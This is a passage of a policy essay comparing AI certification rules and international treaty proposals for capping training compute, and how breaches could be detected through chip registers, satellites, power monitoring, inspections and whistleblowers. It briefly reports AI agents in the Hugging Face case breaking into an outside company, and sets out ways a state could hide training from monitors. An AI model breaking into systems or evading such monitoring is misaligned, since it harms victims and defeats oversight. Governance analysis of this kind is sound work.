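| Ability shown | 5 dangerous, 2 harmless | Blocked | Blocked, if the tests convince a court |
| Unclear | 4 dangerous, 28 harmless | Blocked | Released |
| Ability ruled out | 1 dangerous, 60 harmless | Released | Released |
| **Mistakes** | | 1 dangerous model released, 30 harmless ones blocked | 5 dangerous models released, 2 harmless ones blocked |

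Anthropic's draft would probably allow the release of more than five of the dangerous models, since the government would have to prove that the harm was both possible and imminent.

Blocking the 32 unclear models is worthwhile if the harm from releasing the 4 dangerous ones exceeds the cost of delaying the 28 harmless ones. If each dangerous model would do $1 billion of damage, the figure in Anthropic's draft, and each day of delay costs $10 million per harmless model, the releases would cost $4 billion and the delays $280 million a day. Blocking would then be worthwhile for about two weeks, provided that the certifier can tell the two kinds apart by the end of that time. If each dangerous model would instead do $100 billion of damage, blocking would be worthwhile for nearly four years. People who want a treaty mostly have the larger harm in mind, so they have good reason to put the burden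 on the developer. They should still want the certifier to work quickly, because every extra month makes the rule harder to defend.

The speed of testing depends on staffing. Commenting on a policy blueprint from OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the blueprint's testing requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to test. With too few testers, models go unexamined under a loose requirement or wait for approval under a strict permission rule. The institute also suggested that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

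A law can also require permission and still put the burden of proof on the government. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a state could require a licence before a film was shown only if the censor had to go to court quickly and prove its case. Under such a rule, the uncertain model would wait for a short fixed period and then go on sale.

This precedent could matter for AI because publishing a model's weights may count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system for weights should still include First Amendment protections. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Court's rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. A treaty can't override the US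 Constitution, so an American court might strike down a cap that required developers to prove their weights were safe before publishing them. Drafters could reduce this risk by applying the main prohibition to training, which looks much less like speech.

### How much discretion officials should have

An official who learns that a public model is helping attackers can't wait for a panel to agree on a definition of danger. The evidence may also have to stay secret, because it might come from spies or be a working jailbreak that would help more attackers if published. Publishing the exact tests would also tell developers what to train their models to pass. Even the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that strongly criticises the administration, accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

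Transformer found it hard to say whether the Commerce Department had acted for safety or to crush a company the administration disliked. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and wanted to designate the company a "supply chain risk". In an article for the think tank, Conner imagines worse cases, such as a president who holds back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family has invested, or who secretly gives one political party early access before an election.

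Conservatives have made the same argument. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in May that a regulatory choke point would "inevitably become a tool of political power". It preferred to let developers share new models with CAISI voluntarily for a few weeks before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done since 2024. The events of June count against that alternative, because the executive order set up a similar voluntary arrangement and the recall followed ten days later. A voluntary system doesn't prevent favouritism if officials can still use other powers against a company that displeases them.

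Conner would give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. A statute could, for example, make an emergency order expire after 14 days unless a judge, who could hear secret evidence in private, extended it. That rule would have ended the June recall five days early or forced the government to justify it to a judge. It would work well in an emergency but poorly as a template for a cap, because a model whose danger was still unclear on the fifteenth day would go back on sale.

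More objective rules leave officials less room for abuse. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways for the government to slow AI development. One would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, so an auditor would check dates and usage. The authors' ideal option is a limit on risk itself, such as less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors judging each company. A risk of 1 percent a month would add up to about 11 percent over a year, so the limit would have to be much lower to be tolerable for long. Lifland and colleagues admit that such assessments are subjective and therefore less robust to government malice or incompetence.

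That weakness would be more serious in a treaty. American developers can at least lobby, sue and vote out their own government. A Chinese laboratory that lost its certificate on secret evidence from American intelligence would assume bad faith, and so would an American one in the reverse case. An international certifier would therefore need published standards and written reasons even more than the Commerce Department does, and it should use secret evidence only for short emergency orders. There was no such certifier on 12 June, when citizens of other countries lost access to Fable through a decision in which their governments had no formal say.

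## How treaty proposals set their tiers

Since 2023, several groups of researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that would stop the largest training runs worldwide. Most borrow the main tool of the EU and American laws, a threshold in training compute, but their thresholds differ by up to a factor of a million. The lowest ban starts at 10^21 FLOP and the highest at 10^27, and the domestic thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 fall between them.

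### A cap, with or without a laboratory above it

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has the simplest design. It would ban the development of any model above a compute limit, which members would review at least once a year. According to the preamble, human-level AI should not be developed until the international community is confident of being able to control it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives the limit as 10^21 FLOP. That is very low, half the 2 × 10^21 FLOP that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

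Some proposals let a shared laboratory exceed the limit that applies to everyone else. In *Taking Control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil would let a single multinational consortium develop models above 10^24 FLOP. Tolga Bilge's *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation* would reserve models above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and ban all models above 2.5 × 10^25. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose the same two steps but define them by risk. Their joint laboratory would handle models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop a model with "unacceptable" risk until adequate controls existed.

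Exempting the consortium is hard to justify if the cap exists because nobody knows how to control a large model. Such a model would be just as dangerous in the consortium's data centre as in a company's. If it is safe enough for the consortium, governments will want to build their own. The best argument for the exemption is that a single laboratory has no rival to race against, so it can stop when a test looks bad. That would help, but the laboratory would still need to know which results should make it stop.

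### A halt at 10^24

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at MIRI, is one of the most detailed proposals. It defines superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. People could keep using the models they already have. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council.

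Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 FLOP because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. The limit was well below the frontier in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and people had used it for most of a year without a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues respond that better algorithms would make a model at the limit more capable by the time an agreement took effect. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 after two years with about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which the agreement would allow with approval.

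That arithmetic also explains the most controversial part of the plan, a ban on research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A second invention of that size would let a permitted run of 10^24 match a prohibited run of 7.2 × 10^24, perhaps with little warning. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could keep track of them. Inspectors would also check that approved runs used only approved methods. None of the domestic laws restricts research in this way, though California's proposed power over recursive self-improvement comes closest.

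The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment (making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend). The other conditions are strong controls on misuse, a globally monitored project to do the development, and a consensus that the alignment methods work for superintelligence. Political leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Most of these conditions concern the state of science and the world, so no developer could meet them by building a safer model. The agreement therefore has a cap but hardly any certification procedure that someone could apply for and pass.

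*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* comes from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. It uses the same two thresholds and sets a procedure for runs between them. A country must report such a run before it starts and provide all the training code, an estimate of the compute and supervised access to the data. If the treaty's agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved. But the agency can extend the period as often as it likes, so the deadline mainly protects developers when the agency fails to act. The country can appeal against an excessive delay. The agency can also pause a run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities.

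A council of 15 countries could authorise exceptions above 10^24 FLOP for safe activities, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, by a two-thirds vote. Ten votes would be enough, so the council could in theory approve an exception that both the United States and China opposed. Neither country seems likely to agree to that. Scher and colleagues' smaller council is less fair to other countries but more plausible.

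### Higher limits, with licences below them

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in four proposals. It calls a threshold *strict* if the treaty bans an activity above it, and *regulated* if the activity needs a licence or monitoring. It reports that Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, both set the strict threshold at 10^27 FLOP and require a licence from 10^25 FLOP.

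| Proposal | Strict, total FLOP | Regulated, total FLOP | Strict, FLOP/s | Regulated, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for later training of an existing model | 10^22 | None | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 Nvidia H100 chips) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

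Two entries in Koopmanschap and Barten's list need some care. The first is *A Narrow Path*, which they list under Miotti's name, making it easy to confuse with the 2023 treaty, whose limit is a million times lower. The second is the figure of 10^25 for Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions 10^25 as an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, and crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny. That sounds more like a regulated threshold than a strict one. Koopmanschap worked on both papers and may know what the group intended, but the figure is best treated as an illustration.

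A ban at 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped any training run whose size is publicly known, not even Grok 4's at about 5 × 10^26. The two proposals date from 2025, when it was more natural to assume that a much more capable model would need a much larger run. Anthropic has since advanced the frontier with less than 10^26. A developer with its methods could use more than ten times as much compute and stay under the ban, so nearly all of the restriction would have to come from the licences required between 10^25 and 10^27.

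The speed limits may be stricter than they look. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 10^19 FLOP/s is roughly 10,000 chips. If the limit in *A Narrow Path* applies to the computers used for training, and those computers run at 40 percent of full speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take nearly eight years. A 100-day run could reach only about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the speed limit would be the real cap. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher and would allow 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days.

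Al Ramiah and colleagues focus less on where to set the compute threshold than on making it physically hard to exceed. Their "Compute Pause Button" would build limits into chips, restrict who can buy them, and temporarily halt training above the threshold. A panel of experts would meet regularly to revise the threshold. The proposal would not use tests for dangerous abilities to trigger the pause, because nobody can list in advance every way an advanced model could go wrong.

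Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues propose at the end of their review, developers who exceed a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable, but no ban would be automatic. Of these designs, the treaty most resembles the blocking powers in the American bills. It would be the least burdensome for a developer whose model is harmless, but it relies heavily on tests. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute, which said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet "act as a 'certification' function". If a model's test results were unclear, the outcome would depend on who has the burden of proof, as with the American bills.

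### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries and their legal systems, instead of judging individual models. To be certified, a country's AI rules would have to meet an international standard. Each certified country would then license its own developers. Other countries could refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, or to sell those countries AI hardware. Scholefield and colleagues give the proposal's threshold as 10^24 FLOP.

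Belfield connects the same idea to existing domestic law. Governments would start with what some of them already ask for, such as notice of a large training run, and gradually make it stricter. Developers would first give notice, then submit a written argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually need the regulator's approval. Regulators would likewise start by receiving test results and eventually gain the power to refuse release. An International AI Agency would monitor these national systems, and countries without a certified system could not import advanced AI chips.

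This arrangement has an advantage over a world certifier because a government would rather show its secrets to its own regulator than to an agency staffed by foreigners. It also suits countries with different legal traditions. The penalty has some force because many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies. By Belfield's count, the industry is more concentrated than the one for nuclear materials, where each controlled item has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

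The penalty works best on the countries that matter least. Most states can't make advanced chips and would need a certificate to buy them. But the United States has the companies that design the best ones, so a threat to cut it off would be fairly weak, and China is building its own chip industry. Certifying countries could get most of the world to follow an agreement between the two leading powers, but it probably couldn't replace that agreement.

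Belfield also wants the compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP when the paper was written, to rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier models. A rising threshold makes sense for deciding whom to inspect, but not for a cap on dangerous models.

### Three training runs under ten sets of rules

Suppose three companies, each with $600 million in yearly revenue, train language models from scratch to sell in Europe and California. The first uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the second 5 × 10^25 and the third 2 × 10^26. Suppose also that each proposed treaty is in force and covers the country where the companies train.

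| Rules | 5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lighter duties for general-purpose models | Presumption of systemic risk, with heavier duties unless the provider rebuts it | Same |
| California | No frontier duties | No frontier duties | Published framework, risk summaries and incident reports |
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Bilge | Joint laboratory only | Ban | Ban |
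| Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | Ban | Ban |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, if 10^25 is strict | No restriction | Ban | Ban |
| Trager and colleagues | Below the threshold | National licence under international standards | Same |
| *A Narrow Path* | No licence for the run | Licence | Licence |
| Aguirre | No licence for the run | Licence | Licence |
| Belfield, at 10^26 | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Risk assessment, and later prior approval |

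The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require a company above its compute threshold to undergo the audits, but would let it continue unless the institutes ordered a pause. It would not ban any of the three for size alone.

The laws and proposed treaties disagree most about the second run. It is slightly larger than the training run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has been available to download since 2024. California's law does not cover it, while the EU presumes that the resulting model has systemic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says more generally that the EU regime covers more models than any US state law. Four of the proposed treaties would ban the run, and three would allow it with a licence. These answers must reflect different views of the danger. Scher and colleagues would ban the run mostly because they can't rule out that something near that scale is dangerous, while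 Aguirre would let a licensing authority review it first.

The first run would attract little attention under domestic law, yet it is 500 times over Miotti and Wasil's limit. It could also need a licence under *A Narrow Path*, depending on the speed of the hardware used. A company with 1,000 H100 chips could finish the run in about two weeks, but those chips have ten times the proposal's regulated speed of 10^17 FLOP/s. With 100 chips, which would be at about that speed, the run would take nearly five months.

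### What the drafts keep from domestic law, and what they drop

Besides using compute as the measure, the treaty proposals borrow other features of domestic law. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* requires a report before a training run starts, much as the EU does for runs that will exceed its threshold. As a model for quick revisions, Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the European Commission's power to amend its threshold without going back to parliament. Belfield's whole scheme assumes that domestic rules come first.

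The most important omission is the right of rebuttal. In the earlier European example, Babelwerk could argue that its multilingual model was weaker than its compute suggested. Under If Anyone Builds It's draft, the same model, at 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, would be at 13 times the limit, and Babelwerk would need its government to persuade ten members of the council to vote for an exception. The draft also presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence, and the article that creates this presumption includes no way for a developer to disprove it.

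Leaving out rebuttal is consistent with Scher and colleagues' argument that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and that a ban has to take effect before anyone trains the dangerous model. A rebuttal before training could rest only on forecasts. But without rebuttal, the ban depends on choosing the right limit, and they admit that nobody knows what it is. Provisional permission, based on forecasts and checked by tests during training, would make a low limit easier to accept.

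The draft is also much stricter with companies that modify an existing model. It treats any further training of a model from before the treaty as post-training, with a limit of 10^23 FLOP. The retailer in the earlier example used 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune its model. That is far too little to make it a provider in Europe, but it would be illegal under the draft treaty. The retailer could cut its data from 20 billion tokens to 16 billion and apply for approval, or to 1.6 billion and not need approval. The limit applies to each run, so a developer might try to improve a model through dozens of small runs unless the agency counted them together.

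The draft fixes one problem with the European Commission's way of counting operations. It uses the higher of the total number of operations and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, so a developer couldn't lower its count by changing the number format.

Unlike thresholds in the American laws, none of the strict limits depends on a company's revenue. The draft treaty also requires the agency to keep reported training runs confidential unless they break the rules, whereas the state laws rely on publication. The public would then have to trust the agency, but governments would probably insist on confidentiality because a report containing all the training code would be very useful to a rival.

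### Slowing down at home first, and the talks between the US and China

The AI Futures Project has tried to design domestic rules that could later become international ones. Lifland and colleagues' August paper gave four options, including the nine-month delay and the monthly risk limit. The simplest option was a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The fourth would require each company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety work that it publishes, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Lifland and colleagues think these options are also promising for an international agreement, with some differences.

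An international version of the compute shares would need at least two changes. First, a military laboratory may have no outside customers, so its government would have to put most of the laboratory's chips to some other harmless and verifiable use. Second, states would probably want a ceiling on the absolute amount of compute, because a limit on shares lets the total grow. If a country built ten times as many chips, its 5 percent would be ten times as much compute, and its rivals would feel pressure to build more.

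The project's later proposal has the same difficulty. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes having auditors verify how companies use their compute, and capping research into more capable AI at, for example, 15 percent of that compute. In the paper's example, a company starts at 64 percent, so once its total compute had grown a little more than fourfold, 15 percent would provide as much research compute as 64 percent did before. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They consider this too short and would use the year to put a more durable regime in place, such as Scher and colleagues' agreement or the AI Futures Project's own Plan A.

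Lifland and colleagues make a reasonable case for moving first. They argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less to steal. But it would not slow China indefinitely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

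The United States and China have agreed on very little so far. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Voice of America reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included it.

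None of these reported commitments contains a compute threshold, a ban or a certifier. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use the dialogue to write joint guidelines with China on the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify an agreement. These steps would roughly match the first stage of Scher and colleagues' plan, which starts with transparency and confidence-building and works up to the full ban.

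## Detecting a breach when a state is the developer

Domestic compute thresholds rely on developers to report themselves. A provider in Europe estimates its own compute and notifies the Commission, and a company in California decides for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations. This works tolerably well because a government can demand records from a company that lies. A treaty would also have to catch a government that secretly trains a model above the cap, but no higher authority can demand that government's records.

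### What makes a company's report believable

The Hugging Face attack shows how outsiders can check a company's reports. The victim noticed the break-in, and according to California's complaint, the state's investigators then learned of far more incidents than OpenAI had made public. Subpoenas, fines and whistleblower protections also pressure companies to report honestly.

Suppose instead that a defence ministry had been testing the same models in a laboratory with no internet connection. The agents could not have broken into an outside company, so no victim would have raised the alarm. A foreign prosecutor can't subpoena a ministry, and a domestic one may lack the security clearance or answer to the same leader as the ministry. A fine would only move money around the state's budget. An employee who disclosed the tests might go to prison for revealing secrets. If another country sued, the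 court could not hear the case unless the ministry's government had accepted its jurisdiction.

Domestic law mostly doesn't try to cover a secret government laboratory. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. The Act's duties for general-purpose models also apply only to models on the market, and a secret military model would never be placed there. California excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the US Constitution would largely stop a US state from regulating a federal laboratory anyway. The defence exemption already appears in a treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024.

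The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no such exemption, but at sensitive sites inspectors could have less physical access and rely more on automated checks. Militaries and intelligence agencies probably wouldn't accept anything more intrusive, but the sites that other countries suspect most would then get the lightest checks.

### Three ways around a compute cap

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the policing of a compute cap into three problems: preventing forbidden work on chips that inspectors know about, keeping newly made chips from escaping oversight, and finding existing chips that nobody declared.

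Scher and colleagues would start by having each country register its AI chips. Within 120 days, the country would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing speed of 16 Nvidia H100 chips) into declared facilities. It would give the treaty's technical body the chips' types, locations and serial numbers, update the list at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that a country couldn't report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere.

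New chips are the easiest to control because few companies are involved in making them. ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) therefore recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding rogue data centres. The main exception is China, whose own chip industry could leave some of its output unreported.

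Existing chips are much harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, but the paper estimates that around a million could remain unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

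### How long a hidden cluster needs

An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. If a real training run achieves half of that, each chip does about 9.9 × 10^14, and the time a run takes is

t = C / (n × 9.9 × 10^14) seconds

where C is the training compute in FLOP and n is the number of chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP on 1,000 chips takes about 10^7 seconds, or 117 days.

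| H100-class chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

Scher and colleagues use the same assumptions and call them realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilisation, every run would take two and a half times as long. Inspectors should plan for the shorter times, since a cheat would choose the faster method.

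A low cap would leave inspectors little time to catch a breach. Under the draft agreement, a country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to hold a surprise "challenge" inspection. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, so the decision would have to come within the first four hours to guarantee that inspectors arrived before the run ended. The finished model might be a 100-gigabyte file, which fits on a memory stick. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would give inspectors nearly four months to find the same cluster.

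A cheat could also use fewer chips and wait. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a formula for the longest training run worth starting. Beyond that length, someone who starts later with better chips and methods will finish first:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months. Parshall estimates that it would be about two years under a treaty that slowed all three. So the better the treaty works, the longer a cheat can wait for a training run to finish. In two years, 16 chips can reach 10^24 FLOP, about 160 can reach 10^25, and about 1,600 can reach 10^26.

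Those chips don't have to be in one building. In *distributed training*, separate "islands" of chips each train a copy of the model and periodically exchange updates. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives decentralised training as an example of research that a treaty might have to ban because it would endanger verification.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

Satellites can find large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on such a small building. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

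These results assume that nobody is hiding the site. A government could put it underground, disguise it as a factory or give it its own power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips "cannot be ruled out" if a state actively conceals them. According to the table above, a site at the top of that range could reach 10^26 FLOP in 12 days.

Electricity records could reveal far smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Few businesses have such a steady load, so a cluster with its own meter would stand out. There is a good precedent in British Columbia, where cannabis growers in the early 2010s were stealing electricity at roughly 4,000 sites, each drawing about as much as a 16-chip cluster. The utility compared the power it sent down each line with the power its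 meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

A careful cheat would hide the chips behind the meter of a much larger customer. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to conceal 16 chips, and that inspectors would have to visit them at random. If they visit n of N possible sites, each hidden cluster escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and all k clusters escape with probability (1 − n/N)^k. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, they need

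n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

The first two rows below are Parshall's results for a two-year search, and the third applies the same formula to a lower cap.

| Size of the secret run | Hidden 16-chip sites | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | About 130 | About 2,600 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | About 24,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | About 91,000 |

US workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so a government could feasibly carry out the searches in the first two rows on its own territory, but probably not the one in the third. Lowering the cap makes the search harder because a violator needs fewer sites.

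Foreign inspectors would fall far short of these numbers. Scher and colleagues allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Over two years, 40 random visits would have about a 2 percent chance of hitting one of 130 hidden sites, so nearly all visits would have to follow up a tip. The inspections also require consensus on the agreement's governing council. Read literally, that rule lets the United States or China veto an inspection of itself.

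Parshall's method also needs accurate meter data. The utility in British Columbia wanted to find the thieves, but a state utility that supplies a secret laboratory could falsify its records. A rival could ask to install its own meters on the grid, but those meters would also show when munitions factories and military bases were busy.

Arms control negotiators faced a similar problem in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Seismograph readings could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspectors could double as spies. That year's treaty did not ban underground tests. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept, rather than findings from seismology.

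### Checking what declared chips are doing

A country could also cheat by registering a cluster for answering users' questions and secretly training a model on it. Training makes chips draw power in a regular rhythm, which Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, model as a signal that an inspector could read from a facility's power meter. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested the idea on a single Nvidia H200 chip. A classifier told training apart from other work with 97 percent accuracy, using five-second recordings of the chip's power use. The researchers then disguised training in four ways. A detector hardened against disguises caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of them, even though it had not been trained on the one being tested. It caught less under the fourth, and a state would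 presumably look for more disguises like that one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests another method, in which operators declare all the work their chips do. Inspectors would rerun samples of that work on a small cluster that both sides trust, then check whether the declared work adds up to the total estimated from power meters and other sensors.

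The accuracy this requires depends on the cap and the size of the site. In 30 days, 10,000 chips at half speed perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. If the cap were 10^24 operations, a secret run of that size would be 4 percent of the total, so inspectors would have to account for the site's computing to within 4 percent every month. On a site with 100,000 chips, the margin would be 0.4 percent. With a cap of 10^26, the accounts for the larger site could be off by more than a third without hiding a forbidden run in a single month, though inspectors would still have to stop small discrepancies from adding up over time.

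Security features built into chips could eventually log what each chip does. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a state trying to cheat covertly. China would also have to trust that American-designed chips contained no back doors. Until then, Scher and colleagues propose stationing inspectors at the sites and switching off any chips that can't be verified.

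### People who might talk

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Scher and colleagues would void secrecy agreements that prevent people from reporting violations, and offer asylum and safe travel to whistleblowers and their families. They note that nuclear safeguards lack such protections. Their draft also provides for interviews with AI researchers.

The value of such a programme depends on how many people know the secret. If each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 staff has an 87 percent chance of exposure that year, while one with 20 staff has an 18 percent chance. A government would choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the true chances could be much lower. But distributed training gives more people a chance to discover the project. Parshall estimates that every 16-chip site needs about one hands-on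 repair a year, and electricians and the host's staff may notice the equipment too.

| Method | What it can detect | At what scale | How mature it is | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and production tracking | New chips that go missing | Single chips, but weak for those already sold | Sales records exist, but no international register does | How much computing power a country has, and where |
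| Satellites | Large data centres | About 10,000 chips and up, without concealment | In use | Little that it can't already see |
| Electricity monitoring | Steady, unexplained loads | 16 chips with their own meter, if the data are honest | Utilities use it against theft | Activity at factories and bases |
| On-site inspection | Chips in a particular building | Any | Long used in arms control | Whatever inspectors see |
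| Sensors and reruns of declared work | Training disguised as permitted use | Single chips in experiments; thousands in proposals | Early research | Models and code, if the trusted cluster leaks |
| Security features in chips | What each chip ran | Every chip that has them | Years from resisting a state | The same, if the features fail |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites, false declarations, secret research | Best for large projects | Ready now | Unrelated secrets the person knows |

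### Why abilities are harder to verify than compute

Inspectors can look for the chips and electricity that forbidden training needs. A dangerous ability exists only in a model's file, and inspectors can detect it only when someone runs the model. Under a treaty that capped abilities, they would therefore still need most of the methods above to find the models, and would then have to test them.

*Confidential computing* could help with testing. It uses hardware to run an agreed program on encrypted data from two parties, so that neither sees the other's. A rival could test a model without getting its weights, and the model's owner would not see the questions in advance. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute tried this in a pilot with Anthropic, but they expect current versions to be hackable. Inspectors would also need proof that the model they tested was the one the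 government used, which again raises the problem of checking how its developer trained it.

Even with an honest model and secure hardware, the result depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5 percent of single attempts. If testers allow 20 independent attempts and count any success, the figure rises to 64 percent. A government could truthfully report the 5 percent. Thorough testers also adapt their questions to the model's answers, and may want to fine-tune it or give it tools. A fixed test that reveals only a pass or a fail best protects the owner's secrets, but it is weaker because it limits this kind of probing.

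A company has some reason to test thoroughly, since it may be liable if a released model causes harm. A government with a secret military model has much less reason to, especially if a high score would make the model illegal. It could run a few easy tests and keep everything else classified.

A compute cap doesn't control what people do with existing models. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for forbidden research. They want an agreement before models become good enough at such research for this difficulty to matter. It may already be too late for that, because AI is doing a growing share of the leading laboratories' research.

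### Whether verification can be good enough

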